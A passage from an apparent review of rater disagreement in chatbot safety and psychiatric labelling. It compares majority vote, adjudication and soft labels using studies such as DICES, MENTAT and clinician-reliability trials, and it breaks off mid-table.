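Without the excluded raters, each conversation in the smaller set has 104 ratings. About 60% of these are "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A rating counts as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the detailed safety questions, so someone who wrongly ticked "yes" at random on 1% of the questions would label about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

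Which demographic group agrees most depends on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues report that Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other racial and ethnic groups did on a measure of inter-rater reliability. On two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. A group that calls nearly everything safe will score high on measures of this kind even if its members disagree about the difficult cases. After exclusions, the groups had between 13 and 25 members, so a few unusual raters could affect a group's result. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some characteristics influence safety judgements more than others.

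In-house trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. With 104 raters per conversation, which raters happened to be chosen can explain little of such a lopsided gap. The experts wrote the rating guidelines and may have applied a stricter standard than the public does.

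Researchers have since used DICES for other purposes. *SimBench* (2025) made 27,748 questions from the larger set to test whether language models can reproduce the spread of people's answers. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) used DICES to show how to document raters' demographics in a form software can read.

### MENTAT: keeping clinicians' disagreement

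*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) presents MENTAT, a dataset that preserves disagreement among clinicians. Nine doctors in American psychiatric care wrote and rated its 203 multiple-choice questions about everyday psychiatric work. The 146 questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer each, and the doctors debated any conflicts about them. The researchers designed the other 57 to have several plausible answers. These questions concern triage, such as whether to admit a patient against their will, and documentation, such as which billing code fits a visit.

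Eight of the doctors scored every answer to these 57 questions from 0 to 100 for validity. The website randomized the order of the answers and the starting positions of the sliders, so that neither would bias all the doctors in the same direction. Agreement on individual questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8. Most projects would have discarded or rewritten the questions with the lowest agreement, but Lamparth and colleagues kept them all, because discarding them might have removed the ambiguity the team wanted to capture.

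They then turned the scores into soft labels. If a doctor gives answer A 80 points and answer B 60, the method records only that the doctor prefers A. From all such comparisons, it estimates a strength *β* for each answer with the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(*β*<sub>B</sub> − *β*<sub>A</sub>))

An answer whose strength is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of comparisons. Extra terms for each doctor account for differences in how doctors use the scale, such as how sharply they separate good answers from bad ones. The method then converts the strengths into five probabilities that add up to 1.

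Comparisons remove the effect of generous and strict scorers, but they also remove information needed for a safety label. A doctor who considers all five answers dangerous and scores them between 5 and 15 can produce the same preferences as one who considers all five acceptable. The 657 sets of scores average 11.5 per question, but only eight doctors took part, so some must have rated the same question more than once. Repeat ratings measure a doctor's view more precisely, but they don't increase the number of doctors whose views are represented.

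Most of the ambiguous questions still had one or two answers that violated clinical procedure or were factually wrong. One expert identified these answers, and the team set their probabilities to zero. In effect, MENTAT uses adjudication for clear mistakes and soft labels for the rest. This approach is sensible, although a second expert should probably have checked the first one's judgments.

### How much three votes can show

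Few safety teams can afford eight clinicians per item, let alone 104 raters. Three raters can produce only four shares: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If a share *p* of all suitable raters would call a reply unsafe, the share among *n* randomly chosen raters has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 67% of raters would call a reply "unsafe" (*p* = 0.67), the standard error with three raters is 0.27. Only 44% of the time would two of the three say "unsafe", which is the right share. In 30% of cases all three would say "unsafe", and the reply would look uncontroversial. With 20 raters the standard error falls to about 0.11, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 90 raters.

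In training, these errors cancel out across many similar replies because some shares are too high and others too low, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is still 0.67. Majority labels don't average out to the true share. Three raters would produce a majority for "unsafe" on 74% of such replies, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to predict 0.74. If only 10% of raters would call a reply unsafe, it would learn to predict 0.03. So if the aim is to predict how a population of raters would divide, small panels are a reason to keep the shares, even though each share is imprecise.

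The errors matter more when a team wants to know which items are contested. Kohli trained classifiers on DICES-990 with different numbers of raters per conversation and measured how much of the gain from soft labels with 58 raters each number achieved. Three raters achieved 90% of the gain in matching the overall distribution of votes, but only 62% in recognising which conversations divided people. Twenty raters achieved 97% and 90%, respectively. Kohli calls this safety experiment exploratory, but the same pattern appeared on the sentence pairs. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers for their medical sentences stabilised at 15 to 20 raters.

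A cheaper partial remedy is to add a fraction of a vote to each possible label before calculating the shares. Adding half a vote to each side turns a 3–0 result from 1 into 0.875, which allows for the possibility that a fourth rater might have dissented. Kohli found that a similar correction made ten raters almost as good as 100 for matching the distribution, though it did not clearly help to identify contested items. A team could also send split items to more raters, but it would miss many contested items, because three raters would all agree on a third of the replies that divide the wider pool two to one.

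### Doubt, division and carelessness

A soft label of 0.5 can come from ten raters who were all unsure, or from five who were certain a reply was safe and five who were certain it wasn't. Unsure raters may need to see more of the conversation, but that may not resolve a disagreement between confident raters, and the company may have to choose between their standards.

Asking raters how confident they are can help distinguish doubt in individual raters from disagreement between them. DICES offered an "unsure" option, and MENTAT's sliders let doctors express degrees of validity. Plank reports that flags for rater uncertainty on individual items proved useful for evaluation in another project. Suppose three raters put the probability that a reply is unsafe at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. A simple vote would record a two-to-one split, but their average is 0.53 and none of them feels strongly. The team should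 store all three numbers, because an average alone doesn't show whether the raters were unsure or disagreed. People also use these scales differently, so one rater's 0.6 may express as much confidence as another's 0.9.

Careless mistakes are a harder problem for soft labels. If each rater has a 10% chance of misreading a plainly unsafe reply, soft labels train the classifier to give such replies a 90% chance of being unsafe. Majority votes of three raters would train it to give 97%, which is closer to the truth. The same calculation counted against majority vote earlier because voting reduces the minority's influence, which distorts the labels if the minority had a valid reason to disagree but improves them if it made a mistake.

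Advocates of soft labels therefore need a way to remove mistakes without removing dissent. Aroyo and colleagues excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This catches people who were careless throughout, but not a good rater who skimmed one conversation. CrowdTruth compares each rater's answers with everyone else's, after setting aside the vaguest sentences so that raters aren't penalized for receiving a difficult batch. It marks a rater as low quality only if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with no other individual. That rule protects a small group who share a view, but it would not protect a lone dissenter, such as the only clinician on a panel who has treated patients from a particular culture. Plank lists separating errors from real variation as an open problem in the field, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge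 that DICES does not solve it.

### Who makes the final choice

A classifier that blocks messages also needs a threshold, and whoever sets it decides whether a message with a score of 0.4 goes through. Soft labels let a company postpone that decision until deployment, so it can choose a stricter threshold for teenagers than for adults without relabeling the data.

Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts are likely to disagree, the system should have a third option besides blocking and allowing, which is to behave more cautiously or pass the case to a person. This would be valuable for replies about suicide and self-harm, which were among those their psychiatrists disagreed about most. But the classifier would have to recognise contested items, and this was the ability that got worse by the largest amount in Kohli's experiments when there were only three raters.

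Jury learning makes the choice of raters explicit, but a developer could still try different juries until one gave the verdicts the developer wanted. Gordon and colleagues hold the developer responsible for choosing well. Bachmann and colleagues want the people a system affects to have a say, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group's preferences receive.

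## Do experts disagree through error or through different standards?

Such a council could weigh one standard against another, but it would have no reason to give weight to a label based on a misread sentence. The choice among the three methods therefore depends on why raters disagree. Majority vote works best when raters share a standard and make independent mistakes. Adjudication works best when somebody has missed a line or the policy is vague, because discussion can then correct the label or the policy. Soft labels are most useful when competent raters would still disagree after checking their work.

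Here, an error is a label that the rater would withdraw after checking it, or one that breaks the task's policy. Raters with a different standard would give the same label again and could defend it. Researchers can't tell the two apart from one round of labels, but they can look for evidence in repeat ratings by the same person, consistent gaps between raters, patterns in which labels raters confuse, and the reasons raters give.

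### Repeat ratings

Suppose that rater A has a probability *p*<sub>A</sub> of calling a certain reply unsafe each time A reads it, and rater B has a probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. If all the ratings are independent, then

chance that A and B disagree = average chance that a rater contradicts their own earlier label + (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)²

Averaged over many replies, the last term measures lasting differences between the two raters. If two clinicians disagree on 30% of replies and each reverses 12% of their own labels when rating the same replies again, inconsistency accounts for 12/30, or 40%, of their disagreement, and lasting differences account for the other 60%.

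A thoughtful rater may be inconsistent about a borderline reply without being careless. A lasting difference between raters can come from error rather than different standards, because a rater who misread the policy on the first day will keep making the same mistake. The calculation also fails if raters remember their first answers, so researchers need to leave a long interval between ratings.

In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters rescored some of the images after five months. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their earlier ones, significantly higher than the correlation between different raters. Some of the disagreement between raters therefore came from each rater's own inconsistency, and some came from lasting differences between them.

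Even one person's inconsistency can follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels. Months later the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sequences of labels were similar but started one step apart. If the labels had come from two people, a researcher might have concluded that those people held different theories of the myths.

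### Constant gaps in strictness

Suppose one psychiatrist scores three replies 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. They agree about which reply is best, but their ICC is 0.33 because this form of ICC counts the gap between their averages as disagreement. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores (recentring) would raise the ICC to 1.

In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teamwork, four raters gave average scores ranging from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero, yet the raters' scores for the teams correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.55. The differences in average score did not distort comparisons between teams, because every rater scored every submission. In a safety dataset where different people rate different items, a reply can look worse only because a strict rater scored it.

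Experts who differ in strictness may still agree about what happened. For *FIGS* (2026), which evaluates sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in chatbots, trained raters scored conversations on a four-point scale and listed the rules the chatbot had broken. They chose exactly the same score only a little over half the time, but were within one point of each other on 92% of sycophancy ratings, compared with 62.5% expected from random scoring. The overlap between two raters' lists of broken rules was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.83 when they agreed on the score. Part of that rise occurred because the form limited which rules a rater could list for each score.

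Statistical models can also distinguish a consistently strict rater from an erratic one. *VetScore* (2026) describes a model that estimates how harmful each claim in a veterinary answer is and where each rater places the boundaries between scores. The model's predictions fit a consistently strict rater's scores more closely than an erratic rater's. The model ranked the raters by strictness more reliably (0.99) than it ranked the claims by harm (0.76), but it couldn't show which rater's strictness was right.

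### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of why clinicians disagree about chatbot replies. They wrote 90 prompts about ten risks, such as colluding with delusions or supporting continued substance use. For each risk, the prompts combined three levels of clinical severity with three levels of directness, from hints to plain statements. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

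After practicing together for 90 minutes, the three psychiatrists independently scored all 360 replies without knowing which model had written each one. They used eight five-point scales, two for harm and six for quality. A score of 5 was always the best, so on the harm scales it meant no foreseeable harm. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, as explained below.

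| Scale | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C | ICC | Highest possible ICC after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | 0.31 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | 0.35 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | 0.37 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.30 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | 0.75 |
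| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.45 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.44 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.37 |

The psychiatrists disagreed considerably on every topic and somewhat more on the most dangerous ones. Disagreement was greatest about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a score was on average 0.60 points from the three raters' mean. The average was 0.57 for self-harm, 0.56 for delusions and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest of any topic. The difference between suicide and ADHD is small, at 0.14 points, but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

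After rating the replies, the psychiatrists were interviewed for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A, who works with children and adolescents, judged each reply by asking "could this hurt someone?" and didn't mark it down for missing a chance to engage more deeply. B, who has 13 years' experience with adults, looked for empathy and practical steps that would lead a user to seek help. C stressed culture and stage of development, and argued that a chatbot should be explicit about its limits because it has no information about how isolated a user is or what help is available. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three were applying coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks.

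The scores support this conclusion only in part. C gave the lowest scores for empathy, boundaries and actionability, as the interview would suggest, but the highest on both harm scales. On the scales as printed, those high scores mean that C found the replies the safest. Jafari and colleagues read them the opposite way, as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did, which would fit a consistently demanding outlook. C may have reversed the severity scale, but then an average of 4.73 would mean that C expected most replies to cause death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe. C was probably strict about tone and disclaimers and relaxed about harm, which may still be a coherent outlook but isn't the one the paper describes.

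The raters also used the scales differently. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, as if B had formed one overall impression of each reply and scored both from it. For C the correlation was 0.05, partly because C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries. Across the three psychiatrists, severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the two scales measured almost the same thing.

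### What recentring would fix

The published averages limit how much of this disagreement could come from constant gaps. Recentring changes the ICC as follows:

recentred ICC = ICC × (1 + variance between the raters' averages / average variance of each rater's own scores)

Recentring helps more when each rater's own scores have a smaller variance, but the average score sets a minimum for that variance. For example, whole-number scores with an average of 4.32 have a variance of at least 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.22. The last column of the table uses the minimum variance for each average. For boundaries, it also uses what is known about A's and C's scores, described below, which lowers the upper limit from 0.51 to 0.31. The true figures are probably lower on every scale.

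Even at these upper limits, five of the eight scales, including both harm scales, stay below 0.40, the usual minimum. Recentring might lift relevance, actionability and empathy above 0.40. The averages for empathy are so far apart that almost any result is possible.

More is known about the boundaries scale, because A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s (a 4 to 170 of the 360 replies), and C gave a 2 to 92% of replies. If B's scores varied as much as A's, constant gaps between the raters would account for about two-thirds of the variance in scores, and recentring would raise the ICC from 0.09 to about 0.27. Most of the disagreement about boundaries was therefore a stable difference in strictness, which random slips can't explain and averaging more scores from the same three people wouldn't remove.

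A stable difference between experts may still come from a badly written scale. On the boundaries scale, a 2 meant "no disclaimer" and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 meant a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. Neither description fits a reply that recommends a therapist but never states that it comes from an AI. C seems to have scored such replies on the missing statement, and A on the recommendation. The rubric combined two questions in one scale, though Jafari and colleagues treat the disagreement as a clash of values. Asking the questions separately would probably have removed most of this disagreement and left only the policy question of whether the statement matters.

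Recentring wouldn't settle that question. It would discard C's opinion that nearly all the replies lacked something essential and keep only C's ranking of them. A team that needs safe or unsafe labels would still have to choose the threshold between them.

Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession and that the study's rubric was new. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The disagreement that would remain after recentring could therefore come from inconsistency, case-by-case clinical judgement or both.

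### 1,038 doctors and nine written cases

A much larger study, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg et al., 2026), shows which labels clinicians confuse. Its participants were 1,038 doctors who worked in adult psychiatry in 19 countries in Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine written cases, chosen at random, and picked a diagnosis from a list of 30 disorders in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. As in safety labelling, everyone who rated a case read the same text.

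Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, with an alpha of 0.48. Alpha was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among residents, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and agreement didn't differ significantly with years of experience. If beginners' mistakes had caused most of the disagreement, experienced doctors should have agreed more.

Boberg and colleagues also compared the answers with reference diagnoses that they and senior colleagues had reached by consensus. Overall, 66% of answers matched. The match was 88% to 94% for the cases of depression, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and bipolar disorder, but much lower for schizophrenia and the related schizotypal disorder:

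| Reference diagnosis | Doctors who chose it | Most common other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (case 1) | 37% | OCD, 41% |
| Schizophrenia (case 2) | 43% | Personality disorder, 45% |
| Schizophrenia (case 3) | 54% | Bipolar disorder, 25% |
| Schizotypal disorder (case 4) | 38% | Autism spectrum disorder, 21% |
| Anxiety disorder (case 7) | 73% | Depressive disorder, 17% |
| Personality disorder (case 9) | 72% | Bipolar disorder, 13% |

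In the first two cases, the most common answer differed from the reference. A vote among all the doctors would therefore match the reference on seven of the nine cases (78%), compared with 66% for the average doctor. But small panels would do badly on the hard cases. On the first case, three randomly chosen doctors would produce a majority for OCD 37% of the time and for schizophrenia 31%. Larger panels would not fix this, because with about 210 answers per case, the leads of four and two percentage points are too small to show which diagnosis most doctors would prefer. A soft label would at least record that doctors are split.

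Most of the answers fell on one or two plausible alternatives, whereas random mistakes would have scattered them across the list. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors focused on a prominent feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms, which take precedence under ICD-10. The researchers describe the result as a difference in interpretation.

It could equally be a mistake that many doctors share. If the aim was to apply ICD-10, a doctor who overlooked the order of precedence made an error that a colleague could point out. But the survey didn't tell doctors to work through the criteria systematically, so some may have given the diagnosis they would use in their own clinic. Boberg and colleagues could separate the two explanations by sending the doctors the same cases again with the relevant rule attached. Doctors who then changed their answer would have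 made an error, while the rest would probably have a different idea of schizophrenia.

The reference diagnoses can't show whether experts disagree through error or through different standards. If a case has only one correct answer, then whenever two doctors disagree, at least one is wrong by definition, even if they disagree because they apply different standards. Boberg and colleagues call the references informed points of comparison, not a definitive ground truth.

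### Inferring a rater's policy from the labels

Researchers can also try to work out what rule each rater is following. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or raters may hold different values. The remedies are better training, clearer wording and deliberation about whose values to follow. The method has four steps:

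1. A language model lists the safety-related concepts in a collection of texts. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483, such as "weaponry" and "evasion techniques".
2. Software marks which concepts each item contains.
3. For each rater, an algorithm finds a short set of rules that predicts the rater's "unsafe" labels from those concepts. One rule might be "unsafe if the text mentions explosives". An item counts as safe unless a rule applies.
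4. The researchers compare two raters' rules and look for those that only one of them has.

The first tests used language models as raters. Oesterling and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered this difference from their labels. For five ordinary model raters, the fitted rules or a similar weighted list of concepts predicted 71% to 83% of labels. That accuracy is good for such simple rules but poor for explaining disagreement, because on one of the two datasets, pairs of these raters disagreed on only 10% to 20% of items, while the predictions were wrong on 17% to 29%. A difference between two raters' rules may therefore come from errors in fitting the rules rather than from different standards.

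Oesterling and colleagues then fitted rules to each human rater in DICES and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This is an error that clearer instructions could prevent. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers classed both as policy ambiguity because the policy didn't cover those cases.

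Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to call this unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues treat such differences as evidence of different values, but the older raters may have thought that the task didn't cover misinformation.

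The method shows which features of a text go with a rater's "unsafe" labels, but people must decide whether a rule reflects a misunderstanding, an ambiguity or a value. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the models show what raters disagree on but not why, and that ambiguity and values often overlap, because clarifying a policy means choosing between values. They don't estimate how much disagreement comes from each source. All their examples of error and ambiguity are replies that raters flagged and the experts passed, but in most differences between the experts and the crowd's majority, the experts flagged replies that the majority passed.

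### How much of the disagreement is error

The best estimates come from studies that asked raters to review their labels and the reasons for them. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters labeled whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs that had divided earlier raters. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

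Raters upheld 89% of their own explanations, and at least two of their three colleagues upheld 83%. Dropping the labels that raters no longer defended raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only those that colleagues accepted raised it to 0.69. The ratio of observed to chance disagreement therefore fell from 0.65 to 0.50 and 0.31, respectively. Error thus accounted for about a quarter of the disagreement by the raters' own judgment and about half by their colleagues' judgment.

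Advocates of adjudication and advocates of soft labels would disagree about how to treat the quarter in between, which consists largely of labels that the rater still defends but most colleagues reject. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because raters saw their colleagues' explanations before they judged their own. Some may have been persuaded by a good argument, or may have yielded because they were outnumbered.

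Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the same second round to find out why raters accepted or rejected explanations. About half of the variance that their model could trace to a source came from how strict the rater was, 40% from the sentence pair and 10% from particular combinations of rater and author. Who wrote the explanation hardly mattered in itself. They conclude that the raters were closer to having individual standards than to making errors around a shared one. They add that two people may agree regularly because they learned the same bad shortcut, so the pattern is evidence of different standards but not proof. The percentages are rough because there were only four raters.

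A smaller study used material closer to safety labelling. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had three raters describe what Reddit comments implied, such as who the target was and whether the comment attributed bad behaviour to them. For 47 English comments, the raters then went back over their disagreements and sorted them by cause. The published percentages imply about 166 disagreements across eight questions:

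| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Error alone | 20% |
| Different answers that were both correct | 37% |
| Different but defensible readings | 29% |
| None of these | 14% |

A few disagreements in the last three rows also involved an error. The raters were judging their own work and may have preferred to call a mistake a defensible reading. All three had already agreed that each of the 47 comments had a toxic implication, so the table leaves out disagreements about whether a comment was toxic at all, which is the question that matters most for a safety classifier.

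In both studies, raters attributed only a fifth to a quarter of their disagreement to error. Neither study used clinicians or chatbot replies, so the figure may not carry over to mental health. The constant gaps and patterned confusions in the psychiatric studies can't be used to estimate the share due to error there, because a shared mistake would produce the same pattern as a shared standard. They do show that much of the disagreement isn't random, which weakens the case for majority vote but doesn't establish whether adjudication or soft labels would be better.

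A safety team could, with fairly little effort, estimate how often its own clinicians contradict themselves. If each clinician rated 200 replies again after a month or two, the team would know that person's rate to within about five percentage points. The clinicians could then consult the policy and explain the labels they had given both times, before seeing anyone else's reasons. A label that the policy clearly rules out would count as an error, however often the clinician repeated it. If two clinicians kept opposite labels and the policy allowed both, whoever wrote the policy would need to decide how to label such replies.

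## Does training raters raise agreement?

More training should help if clinicians break a policy because they haven't learned it properly. But "well-trained raters" can mean several things. A clinician may have decades of experience, or a morning's instruction in the criteria for one task. Interviewers may all read their questions from the same script. Two raters may also agree mainly because they saw the same material, which requires no training. These have very different effects on agreement, and a safety team can't get all of them from a workshop.

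### Years in the profession

Experience alone appears to do little to raise agreement. Boberg and colleagues found that it had no significant effect among doctors who diagnosed written cases. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* reports that clinicians in Toronto and Houston had the same average experience, 10.3 years, but their kappas for borderline personality disorder were 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. The mix of patients may explain much of that gap.

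Courts depend heavily on experts' professional standing. In serious criminal cases, Hawaii's courts appoint three mental health professionals to judge independently whether a defendant was criminally responsible. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) reports a kappa of 0.39 for such panels across 150 cases. Agreement was lowest between psychiatrists and community psychologists, at 0.32. Acklin and Velasquez attribute much of the disagreement to examiners relying on their own unstructured judgement. The task is also unusually hard, because examiners must reconstruct a defendant's state of mind at the time of the offence.

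In *DepreSym* (Pérez and Parapar, 2023), a psychologist and two computer scientists followed the same guidelines to judge whether sentences from Reddit showed that the writer had a particular symptom of depression. The psychologist agreed with the consensus of the other two raters on 87.6% of sentences, and one of the computer scientists, a doctoral student, agreed with the consensus of the other two on 86.9%.

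Clinical expertise may still matter a great deal for whether the labels are right, because three people with no clinical knowledge could agree very well and all miss the same warning sign.

### What the DSM-5 clinicians learned

The 279 clinicians in the DSM-5 trial had about four hours of training. A one-hour web session introduced the trial's questionnaires and computer system and briefly covered some of the changes in DSM-5. A three-hour in-person session went through the criteria in more detail and included a mock interview. The clinicians also received a training manual and could practise on a trial version of the system. The published description mentions no test they had to pass or level of agreement they had to reach before they saw patients.

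The researchers kept the training brief on purpose, and it concentrated on new diagnoses and those with major changes. The criteria for major depression had not changed, so clinicians probably received little instruction in diagnosing it and carried on as before. Their kappa of 0.28 for depression is therefore weak evidence of how well they might have agreed after thorough training.

### Structured interviews

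The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID) sets out questions for each diagnostic criterion, though the interviewer can rephrase them, ask for details or challenge an answer. Williams and colleagues (1992) used it in the study of 592 people described earlier. They trained 25 mental health professionals in the interview and paired them at random. The two members of each pair interviewed the same person separately, within two weeks of each other.

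*Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R* (Segal, Hersen and Van Hasselt, 1994) reviews this study and smaller ones in which raters judged recordings. Riskind and colleagues used videotapes of 75 outpatients, and Skre and colleagues used audiotapes of 54 adults from a Norwegian twin study. The table compares their kappas with those from the DSM-5 trial.

| Diagnosis | DSM-5 trial: two ordinary interviews | Williams: two SCID interviews | Riskind: one SCID on video | Skre: one SCID on audio |
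|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.65 | – | 0.94 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.56 (bipolar I) | 0.84 | – | 0.79 (two cases) |

The first two columns come from separate interviews, so shared material can't explain why the SCID kappas are higher. Training and the interview script probably account for some of the difference, but the studies also used different patients and different editions of the manual. Every SCID interviewer had both the training and the script, so we can't tell which helped more.

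Agreement can still be low when trained interviewers follow a strict script. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (Hoyer, Voss and colleagues, 2020), 60 people answered a standardized interview twice, nine days apart on average. The 25 interviewers had trained for several days, then practised and earned a certificate. Programmed rules turned the answers into diagnoses, so the interviewers had little room to apply the criteria differently. Kappa between the two interviews was 0.90 for PTSD but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

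For most disorders, more people met the criteria at the first interview than at the second. The interview lasted about two hours, and some people may have learned that answering "yes" leads to more questions. Whatever the reason, training interviewers can't stop people from changing their answers. Several of the kappas are also based on fewer than ten cases.

### One recording or two conversations

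Segal and colleagues call disagreement "information variance" when it arises because a patient gives two interviewers different answers, and "rater variance" when the interviewers judge the same answer differently. A joint-interview design measures only rater variance, while a test-retest design measures both.

*Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) used both designs in one study, which is the best way to compare them. Interviewers used the SCID to diagnose 339 psychiatric patients, and a second interviewer saw 218 of them again. Raters also listened to recordings of 49 interviews. The average kappa was 0.80 for the recordings but 0.47 for separate interviews. Patients' reports of their own symptoms were very stable between the two interviews, and changes in those reports were not associated with changes in diagnosis, so real improvement or decline is unlikely to explain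 the lower figure.

One minus kappa gives disagreement as a fraction of the disagreement expected by chance. It was 0.20 for the recordings and 0.53 for separate interviews. If the base rates were similar, disagreement was about three-fifths lower when raters heard the same interview than when they conducted separate ones. By the same calculation, the DSM-III trial's kappas of 0.78 and 0.66 give a reduction of about a third.

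Safety raters all read the same text, so joint-interview studies are the closer comparison. The DSM-5 kappas partly reflect differences between separate interviews, which safety labelling doesn't have. If those differences caused three-fifths of the disagreement about major depression, the kappa of 0.28 would have been about 0.73 with shared recordings. That estimate is probably too high, because Chmielewski and colleagues' interviewers all used the SCID, while the DSM-5 clinicians interviewed in their usual way after little training. More of the DSM-5 clinicians' disagreement may therefore have come from how they applied the criteria.

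Joint-interview figures can also be too high because SCID interviewers can skip the remaining questions about a disorder once they decide that a patient lacks its main symptoms. Anyone who listens to the recording can guess from the omission what the interviewer concluded. Riskind and colleagues avoided this by having interviewers ask every question about the two disorders they studied. Safety raters who work independently don't get such hints about each other's conclusions.

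The World Health Organization tested ICD-11 with a joint design, in which two clinicians judged each patient from the same information. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses of high-burden mental disorders* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 1,806 patients, assessed by 339 clinicians at 28 centres in 13 countries. Agreement still varied widely by diagnosis, with kappas ranging from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

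### What reading leaves out

*Reliability in the DSM-III Field Trials* (Hyler, Williams and Spitzer, 1982) reported that clinicians agreed less when diagnosing from written case summaries than in interviews. Information variance can't explain the lower agreement, because everyone read the same summaries. One drawback of a shared summary is that it omits much that an interviewer could see or ask about, and readers may fill the gaps with different assumptions. The field trial's weak controls may also have inflated the interview kappas.

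A chatbot transcript is unabridged, unlike a summary, but whether it contains enough information depends on what the raters have to judge. It shows whether the chatbot gave the number of a crisis line. Raters judging how close the user is to suicide may lack information they need, much as Hyler and colleagues' readers did. K-Bench fits this pattern, because its clinicians agreed far more often about the chatbot's behaviour than about the user's suicide risk, although risk was rated on a graded scale, where exact matches are harder to reach.

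Safety teams can train raters to handle missing information in the same way, even though raters can't recover what the user never wrote. For example, the policy can state that raters should assume the user is an adult unless the conversation suggests otherwise.

### How VERA-MH trained its clinicians

*VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the suicide-risk study described at the start, gives one of the fuller accounts of training clinicians to rate for a safety benchmark. The clinicians, who had between 8 and 21 years of experience, were introduced to the scoring guide and then rated 40 practice conversations in three rounds. A psychologist rated the same conversations as a reference, and a trainer discussed the results with the clinicians in small groups and one to one.

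The rating form was partly like a structured interview. It had 30 items about the chatbot's behaviour, mostly yes-or-no questions. Each dimension began with questions about the most serious failures. If a clinician answered "yes" to one of these, the software recorded "high potential for harm" and moved on to the next dimension. The clinicians therefore answered the same questions in the same order and did not have to decide how to combine the answers.

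The resulting alpha of 0.77 looks much better than the ICCs of 0.09 to 0.30 that Jafari and colleagues found after 90 minutes of practice. The longer training may have helped, but so may the form, since Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had to place each reply on a five-point scale. The overall figure also conceals large differences between the five dimensions:

| Dimension | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
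|---|---|---|
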